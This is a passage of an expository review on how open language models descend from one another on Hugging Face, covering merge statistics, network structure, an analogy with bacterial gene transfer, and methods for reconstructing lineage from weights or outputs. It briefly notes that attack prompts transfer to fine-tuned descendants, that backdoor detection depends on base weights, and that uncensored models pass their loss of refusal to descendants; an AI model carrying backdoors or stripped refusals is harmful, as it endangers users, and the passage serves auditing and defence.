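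Merges are less rare among language models. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) counted the links in the same dataset whose parent was a text-generating model and found 22,928 fine-tuning links, 11,594 merge links and 10,487 quantization links. A merge with three parents contributes three links, so these figures overstate the number of merged models relative to fine-tuned and quantized ones. The sample is also incomplete, since it includes only 97 adapter links although adapters are very common on the Hub.

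Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Language models also have longer lines of descent. In an analysis of more than 314,000 models, over 96% of vision models were one step from their root, compared with 55% of language models, and over 5% of language models were at least five steps away. Vision developers in this sample mostly started from an original model, while language developers more often built on one another's derivatives, which gives them more branches to merge.

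Horwitz and colleagues also drew a graph of about 63,000 models in 28 components with more than 65,000 links. Taking the rounded figures at face value gives

65,000 − 63,000 + 28 = 2,028 extra links.

The result is uncertain because it is a small difference between two large totals that are reported only as rounded numbers. If there are between 62,500 and 63,500 models and between 65,000 and 66,000 links, then about 1,500 to 3,500 links are extra, or roughly 2% to 5% of all links. The graph covers selected, well-documented parts of the Hub, so the share may be different elsewhere.

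In a later survey, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and built a network of the 685,139 that had a usable link to another model. They counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merged models, so merges are about 2.2% of the derived models. The table shows the formula's results for their network.

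| Part of the network | Models | Links | Components | Extra links | Extra links as a share of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 685,139 | 682,785 | 29,362 | 27,008 | 4.0% |
| Largest component | 299,490 | 324,020 | 1 | 24,531 | 7.6% |
| All other components | 385,649 | 358,765 | 29,361 | 2,477 | 0.7% |

About nine in ten of the extra links are in the largest component, which contains less than half of the models. The other families average 13 models each, and almost all of them are trees. Merging has therefore made the largest component noticeably like a network but has barely affected the rest of the Hub.

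### Whether everything will join into one component

Laufer and colleagues suggest that as merges become more popular, the Hub's graph may go through a "phase transition" after which nearly all models belong to one enormous component. The idea comes from the theory of random networks. If one adds links at random between many separate points, the clusters stay small until there is about one link for every two points, and then a single large cluster forms quickly. On the Hub, the points would be whole families and the links would be merges between them.

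The largest component in Wei and colleagues' network seems to fit this prediction. It holds 43.7% of the models, including Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. Their developers trained these three separately, so links recorded later must have connected their families.

But most merges can't contribute to such a transition, because ordinary merging needs parents with a shared base. *Model Merging* describes an evolutionary merging experiment that used 27 models from the Hub, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B for this reason. Merging two of them adds a link within the Mistral family but leaves the number of components unchanged, so even thousands more such merges wouldn't connect Mistral's descendants to other model families.

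Wei and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often families have joined. They list 61,386 base models, but this count probably includes derived models that others have built on, because the five categories add up to 29,289 more models than the network contains, and almost the same number, 29,286, have both a parent and a child. Excluding these leaves about 32,100 models with no recorded parent. If no families had joined, each component would have exactly one such model, but there are only 29,362 components. At least 2,700 or so links must therefore have joined separate families. The true number of cross-family links is probably higher, because further links between families that are already connected don't change the number of components.

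Some of these joins did not come from combining weights arithmetically. In Wei and colleagues' example, the record lists Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of Google's SigLIP 2 and the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Eagle is a vision-language model in which SigLIP 2 processes images and passes the result to Qwen, which writes text. The two parts have different architectures, so Nvidia could not have averaged their weights. BERT and GPT-2 also have different architectures from Qwen, so ordinary averaging could not have joined their families to Qwen's either.

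Combined models of this kind seem to be rare in the records. Cebrian found that only 12 of the 11,594 merge links from text-generating models led to a vision-language model. But a single link can connect two families of any size, and many such links are missing from the records. About 60% of the vision-language models in Cebrian's data have no recorded parent, though he notes that many such models reuse an existing language model. If developers had listed those language models as parents, the components would be larger and fewer.

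A large component doesn't show that behaviour can spread through it, because the count of components ignores the direction of the links. Two models can belong to the same component without sharing any ancestor. SigLIP 2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are connected through Eagle, but neither has inherited anything from the other. Even if nearly every model on the Hub belonged to one component, an uncensored model could pass its loss of refusal only to its descendants.

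Links between model families would matter more for inheritance if developers could merge weights across families. Some methods aim to do this by realigning separately trained models or combining different architectures, but most published merges use simpler tools. For now, family trees are most likely to join into a single connected network through combined models such as Eagle, which keep the models they are built from largely separate.

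Missing records make any forecast uncertain. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the Hub had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and more than 60% of its models have no documented parent. Wei and colleagues' largest component contains only about 12% of the models they collected. Some of the others have no parent on the Hub, but many must be undocumented derivatives. Recording one missing parent for a fine-tuned model would attach it to a family without adding any links beyond those a tree needs, so a fuller record could have a larger main component and still look more like a tree.

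Merges may also be better documented than other models. Horwitz and colleagues note that developers make many of them with a few popular tools, which usually write the parents' names into the model's documentation. If merges are better documented, their share of all derived models is lower than the 2.2% in the records.

Uploaders also leave out how they made a model, even when they name its parent. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found that more than half of this information was missing across 317,133 language models. They trained classifiers to predict it from each model's configuration file and tags. The predictions raised the number of lineage chains they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning became the most common pattern, and many merges that had seemed isolated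 belonged to longer histories. The predictions label links that were already on record, so they would change the count of merges but not the count of extra links.

### Whether later developers build on merged models

A merge changes the shape of a lineage most if other developers build on it. If it has no descendants, it is a join at the edge of the family, and the rest still looks like a tree. Only about 4.5% of the derived models in Wei and colleagues' network have children, so most merges are probably end points. Exceptions include the chain of 14 merges behind YamshadowExperiment28-7B, from the study of model kinship. If each merge in that chain had two parents, a tree that kept one parent per model would drop 14 links.

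Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had 30% more influence on average than siblings made in other ways, where a model's influence is its downloads plus those of all its descendants. They state that this doesn't show that merging caused the difference. Developers often try several merging recipes and publish the best, which could make a merged model more popular than its siblings whether or not merging itself helps.

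The measure may also favour merged models, because it adds all of a child's downloads to each parent's score, even if the child has three parents that each contributed only a third of the weights. If developers use merged models in further merges more often than those models' siblings, part of the 30% comes from this rule.

Wei and colleagues measure something different, which is whether developers build on a new model or keep building on its parents. They look at the models that appear in the 90 days after its release. X is the number derived from the new model but not its parents, Z the number derived from a parent but not the new model, and Y the number derived from both. Their index is

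(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z),

so it runs from −1, when everyone stays with the parents, to 1, when everyone moves to the new model. In their worked example, X is 3, Y is 1 and Z is 2, and the index is 0.17. The average over all 29,286 models with both a parent and a child was −0.53. Merged models lay mostly towards −1, with a small group near the other end.

It is harder for a merged model to score well on the index than for a fine-tuned one, because Z includes the other new children of all its parents rather than of just one. A merge of three popular models would need to attract more descendants than its three parents combined to score above zero. A negative score is compatible with Horwitz and colleagues' result, because a merged model can have more downloads than its siblings while most developers continue to fine-tune its parents.

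### The debate over the tree of life

Biologists have had a similar argument about gene transfer. Charles Darwin described the relationships between species as a great tree, and in the 1970s researchers began to build a tree of all life by comparing one gene that every cell has. In the 1990s they could compare many genes from the same microbes, and different genes often gave different trees. The molecular biologist Ford Doolittle argued in 1999 that researchers had failed to find the true tree because "the history of life cannot properly be represented as a tree". In his view, bacteria and archaea had exchanged too many genes for a single tree to describe their past.

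Defenders of the tree reply that some genes rarely move between lineages, especially those for protein-making machinery, whose parts must fit together closely. In 2006, Francesca Ciccarelli and colleagues used 31 such genes to build a tree of 191 species. Tal Dagan and William Martin responded that this was a tree of about one per cent of a typical microbe's genes. Both sides agreed that genes move, and disagreed mainly about whether a tree based on so few genes should count as the organisms' history.

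If one counts models, the Hub's records support a tree more strongly than the bacterial evidence does. About 98% of derived models in Wei and colleagues' network are not merges, and the extra links from merges make up only 4% of all links. Merges are concentrated among language models, however, and a tree would leave out much of the ancestry of some popular language models.

An individual merge, however, is more network-like than bacterial gene transfer. A bacterium that has taken up many foreign genes still came from the division of one parent cell, so the cells form a tree even when their genes have mixed. An equal average of two models has no such main line of descent, while an unequal merge does. The Hub's list of parents doesn't include their mixing weights, although some developers publish the recipe.

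When a gene moves to another species, it arrives as a copy of one earlier gene, so biologists can usually draw a tree for each gene, or for shorter stretches where two versions have recombined. A network of species is then a set of such trees that conflict with one another. Layer stacking is similar because each layer in the child comes from one parent. In an averaged model, however, every weight depends on both parents, so no part of the model has a single line of descent. A family tree that recorded only one parent would therefore omit a source of every weight, including those on which the model's refusals depend.

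## Working out a merged model's ancestors from its weights or answers

When someone finds a flaw in a published model, developers need to know which of its descendants share it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that attack prompts optimised on a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models do. It also cites a method for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, that works less well without the base model's weights. Developers also need to know which model is the parent, because a flaw can pass from parent to child but not from child to parent.

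For a merged model, the tester also needs to know each parent's share, because a flaw that only one parent has may nearly disappear when the parents are merged in equal shares.

### How many models have a documented parent

Uploaders name a parent for fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face, according to the 2025 atlas of models by Horwitz and colleagues. The paper gives the share of models without a model card, the page where an uploader describes a model, as over 50% in one passage and over 60% in two others.

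The higher figure is attributed to earlier work, including a count by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*. They examined about 800,000 models and found that 290,000, or 36%, had no card. They then used the language model Llama 3 to read the other 510,000 cards, about 35% of which had no useful information about the model's origin. Together, the two groups make up about 470,000 models, or roughly 60%. This total includes models with uninformative cards, so it is not comparable with the atlas's figures for models with no card.

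Even the informative cards often named only the original base model and skipped the generations in between, so they would not help anyone find the descendants affected by a flaw that arose in one of those generations. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining 330,000 models, or at most about a fifth of all the models, had a card naming the immediate parent. Wei and colleagues' records also had a usable link for only 27% of the models.

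### Family trees from weights

The 2024 paper also introduced MoTHer, a method that reconstructs a family tree from the models' weights. The user must know how many separate trees the collection contains, and whether each model came from broad pretraining or from specialised fine-tuning. MoTHer then works in three steps:

1. Measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models, layer by layer, and take the average. Use these distances to sort the models into separate trees.
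2. Work out the likely direction of each link. Fine-tuning tends to reduce the number of extreme weights, so a parent should have more of them than its child. The measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation. The weights (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) have a kurtosis of 4, while four weights of −1 and four of +1 have a kurtosis of 1.
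3. Find the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty to any link that runs against the expected direction.

In one test tree of 21 models, the weight distance between two models correlated at 0.99 with the number of links separating them. For models made with LoRA adapters, MoTHer replaces distance with the rank of the difference between two models' weights. This rank is at most the adapter's width for a parent and child, but can be as high as the sum of both adapters' widths for two siblings. Using distance instead of rank lowered accuracy on adapters of varying widths from 100% to 78%.

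The main tests used sets of 105 image models, with five family trees in each set. MoTHer placed and directed all the links correctly when the models used adapters of varying widths, 96% when the adapters had equal width, 94% when the models were fully fine-tuned, and 83% when a set mixed adapters with full fine-tuning.

Real models on Hugging Face were much harder to trace. For their atlas, Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer and their new method on three documented families. The table gives the percentage of links each method recovered. The first row is for a trivial rule that attaches every model to the one with the most children.

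| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B family | Llama-3.2-1B family | Stable Diffusion 2 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach everything to the most popular parent | 15.0 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| MoTHer | 32.8 | 19.3 | 50.5 |
| Atlas method | 78.9 | 80.4 | 85.1 |

The atlas method adds rules drawn from how people use the Hub. It assumes that a parent was uploaded before its child, and that quantized copies have no children, which was true of 99.41% of them. The second rule matters most for the Llama family, where accuracy falls to 36.6% without it. These tests could use only families whose uploaders had recorded the parent-child links, and undocumented families may behave differently.

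MoTHer defines every family as a tree, so it never gives a model more than one parent. The atlas method allows several parents, but it reads a merged model's parents from the model card rather than inferring them. Removing this rule lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 3.8 points. When the card lists no parents, the method assigns a merged model one parent, as it would a fine-tuned model.

### Family trees from probabilities and answers

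Many companies offer a model through an online service without releasing its weights. From the model, Ogawa and colleagues' method, TRACE-Edge, needs only the probabilities it assigns to the words of a given text. The user must also know the root model and the fine-tuning tasks, and have example texts for each task.

Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it gives to that task's examples, and the model's descendants tend to keep the increase. To test whether model f is the parent of model m, TRACE-Edge computes the average change in log-probability from f to m on each task. A true parent should differ from its child on only one task, so the score is the largest increase minus the larger of the second-largest increase and the largest decrease.

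Suppose a developer made m by fine-tuning a base model on mathematics and then on summarisation. The table shows how four candidates might score as m's parent.

| Candidate parent of m | Mathematics | Summarisation | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematics model (true parent) | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The base model (grandparent) | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A sibling of m, fine-tuned on translation | 0 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
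| A child of m, fine-tuned on translation | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

TRACE-Edge then chooses the tree with the highest total score. In tests on 25 trees of seven or nine language models, it found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% with other examples of the same tasks. Attaching every model to the root would be right 32% of the time. On the trees built from Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge scored only 23% with the other examples, while attaching every model to the root would score 33%. A simple comparison of weight distances found every link in every tree, though not its direction, so weights are much better evidence when they are available.

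Ogawa and colleagues also give every model except the root exactly one parent, and they state that merging does not fit this framework.

Other methods compare the models' answers. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) treat a prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They give each model 128 unfinished pieces of mathematical text or code and collect 32 continuations of each piece. They keep only the first four characters of each continuation so that they can compare models with different vocabularies. The similarity between two models is 1 if they produce the same continuations at the same rates and 0 if they have no continuations in common. The distance between them is minus the logarithm of the similarity. Neighbour joining, a standard method in biology, then builds a tree from these distances by repeatedly joining close branches.

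PhyloLM's trees of 111 open and 45 closed models mostly grouped them into their known families. For five descendants of Mistral 7B with a documented history, PhyloLM recovered the correct tree from mathematical prompts but misplaced the root when it used code. Neighbour joining places every model at the tip of a branch, so an ancestor included in the tree, such as Mistral 7B, appears as a relative of its descendants and not as their source.

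Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied neighbour joining to 305 models in *LLM DNA*. They asked each model 600 questions from six benchmarks and used another model to convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then used a random projection to compress these lists into one short list, which they called the model's DNA. To test it, they trained a classifier to tell related pairs of models from random ones, using 83 pairs that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs. They trained it on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It classified 92% to 93% correctly across three different conversion models, compared with 74% for a classifier using PhyloLM's distances.

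This test involved telling related models from random pairs, which is easier than telling a parent from a sibling, and it did not cover the direction of descent. Each run tested only about 33 pairs. The distance between two models' DNAs is a poor measure of how much training separates them. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on ten mathematics examples moved its DNA by 0.69, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it by only 0.80.

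### Why a merged model has no place in a tree

Suppose two models, A and B, share a base, and their task vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. This is realistic, since the parents in several of the merging experiments had almost perpendicular task vectors. On a graph, the base is at (0, 0), A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1). Their equal average, C, is at (½, ½), and its distance from each of the other three models is

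√(¼ + ¼) = 0.71.

A rule that picks the nearest model as the parent produces a three-way tie, and no single choice is right because C has two parents.

Choosing the tree with the smallest total distance gives the wrong ancestry, which is worse than a tie. Linking C to each of the other models gives a total of 2.12, while making the base the parent of all three gives 1 + 1 + 0.71 = 2.71. The smallest tree therefore runs from the base to C and from C to A and B, making the merged model the parent of its own parents. MoTHer adds a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance, about 0.28, for each link in the wrong direction, but this raises the total only to 2.68, still below 2.71. Upload dates would rule out this tree, but the tie would remain.

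The full set of distances is more informative than the nearest neighbour alone. A and B are 1.41 apart, exactly the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. This is possible only if C lies on the straight line between A and B, so it would be a strong sign that C was made by averaging them. Further training after the merge would move C off the line.

### Solving for the mixing weights

If the weights of the base and both parents are available, one can calculate how much each parent contributed. The aim is to find the numbers a and b that bring a · τ_A + b · τ_B as close as possible to the child's task vector, τ_C. They satisfy two equations, in which a dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products:

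τ_C · τ_A = a (τ_A · τ_A) + b (τ_A · τ_B)
τ_C · τ_B = a (τ_A · τ_B) + b (τ_B · τ_B)

In the example, τ_A · τ_B is zero and the other products on the right are 1, so a and b are both ½ with nothing left over, which identifies both parents and their shares. An unrelated candidate with a perpendicular task vector would get a share of zero.

The method still works reasonably well when the merge is not a plain sum. In the four-weight example from the first section, the TIES child has changes of +0.9, +0.6, +0.8 and 0. The equations give coefficients of 1.02 for the mathematics parent and 0.80 for the chat parent, and the two parents do not account for 17% of the child's squared length. Both parents are clearly present, although these coefficients are not the mixing weights that the developer chose.

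A missing parent causes more trouble. If B had disappeared from the Hub, the best fit would still give A a share of ½, but half of C's squared length would be unexplained. The calculation can't show whether that remainder comes from a second parent or from later fine-tuning. Closely related candidates are also a problem, because their task vectors point in almost the same direction, so one can substitute for another. Parents late in a long chain of merges are often this alike, and a small error could then assign much of one parent's share to the other.

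Horwitz and colleagues ran a small experiment in 2024 on finding both parents of a merged model. They took three separately trained image models with the same architecture, averaged each pair, and fine-tuned five models from each of the three originals and three averages. Clustering sorted the 30 fine-tuned models into the correct six groups. They then compared each descendant of a merge with the average of each original's fine-tuned group. For the average of the ImageNet and DINO models, the cosine similarities were 0.976 with ImageNet, 0.192 with DINO and −0.001 with the third model, MAE. The two highest similarities identified the parents correctly every time.

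This was an easy case, because separately trained models have almost perpendicular weights and there were only three candidates. Most published merges combine descendants of one base model. The descendants' full weights are nearly identical, so an investigator would have to compare task vectors instead and search among thousands of related models. In their 2025 atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues called recovering several parents a largely unexplored problem.

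### How biologists find transferred genes

One of the two main ways biologists detect a gene that arrived from another species is to look for unusual composition. Species differ in how often they use each of the four DNA letters, and in which of several three-letter codes they use most for the same amino acid. A recently transferred gene keeps the patterns of its old genome. In 1998, Jeffrey Lawrence and Howard Ochman used such evidence to estimate that 755 of the 4,288 genes in a strain of *E. coli* had arrived since its lineage split from that of *Salmonella*, about 100 million years ago. The method is less useful for old transfers, because mutation gradually makes the gene resemble its new genome, and for transfers between species with similar DNA composition.

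The second way is to build a separate tree for each gene and look for conflicts. If most genes place a bacterium beside one relative and a single gene places it beside a distant species, transfer is a likely explanation. Conflicts can also arise when lineages lose different copies of a duplicated gene, or when a gene is too short to give a reliable tree.

The search for conflicting trees would suit merges that keep parts of the parents intact. Each layer of a stacked model should match a layer in one parent, so comparing layers separately would show which parent each came from. Sakana AI's M2N2 changes the mixture at a chosen point in the weights, which should also leave a visible change between layers. TIES leaves a finer pattern, at the level of individual weights. In the four-weight example, the child's first two changes exactly match the mathematics parent's and the third matches the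 chat parent's. Counting such exact matches could reveal both parents, unless rounding or further training had altered the weights.

An equal average produces no conflict of this kind, because every layer mixes both parents in the same proportions. Solving for the mixing weights works better in that case.

### Predicting a model's performance from its relatives

If models resemble their parents, a developer should be able to estimate a new model's benchmark scores from those of its relatives before testing it. Horwitz and colleagues tried this in the atlas on 17,500 descendants of Mistral-7B, of which only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They estimated each model's score by averaging the scores of its five nearest relatives with known scores. The mean error was 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline.

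Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, studied 2,934 models, including merges, from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They identified the merges' parents from model cards and merging recipes. Their method represents each model and each question as a list of numbers, and adjusts the lists to predict which questions each model answers correctly. It penalises large differences between a parent's list and its child's, so results for a well-tested model also inform the predictions for its relatives.

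They compared this method with a neural network that was given each model's size, architecture and type but not its parents, and with a simple average of the relatives' results. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual performance across all the benchmarks.

| Models | With family links | Average of relatives | Without family links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, half of them merges | 0.719 | 0.367 | 0.460 |
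| 200 models of many kinds | 0.579 | 0.523 | 0.256 |

Known ancestry therefore seems to help, but the table overstates its value. The first and last columns come from different kinds of model, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with family links. Tamura and colleagues report a gain of up to 7 to 10 points on certain tasks over ordinary matrix factorisation, which is a closer equivalent of their method. The Qwen correlation of 0.719 is also imprecise. It comes from only 18 models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.89. Both rows pool merged and fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether ancestry predicts a merged model's scores as well as it predicts a fine-tuned model's.

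The method treats every family link alike, so a parent with a mixing weight of 0.1 pulls the prediction towards its own results as strongly as one with 0.9. Including the mixing weights would be an obvious improvement where developers publish them or someone can calculate them.

Such predictions are also possible without known ancestry. Yax and colleagues predicted six benchmark scores from PhyloLM's similarities alone, testing on model families left out of the fitting, and reached an average correlation of 0.68. This figure cannot be compared with those in the table because the models and benchmarks differ, but it suggests that a few thousand short answers can supply some of the same information when nobody has recorded a model's parents.

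Some abilities were easier to predict from a model's relatives than others. In the Qwen family, the relatives' average score correlated at 0.612 with a model's actual score on a test of multi-step reasoning, but at only 0.175 on IFEval, which measures instruction following. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction following more than they change specialised knowledge. Refusal, which comes from the same chat training, may be similarly hard to predict from ancestry, but none of the six benchmarks measures it.
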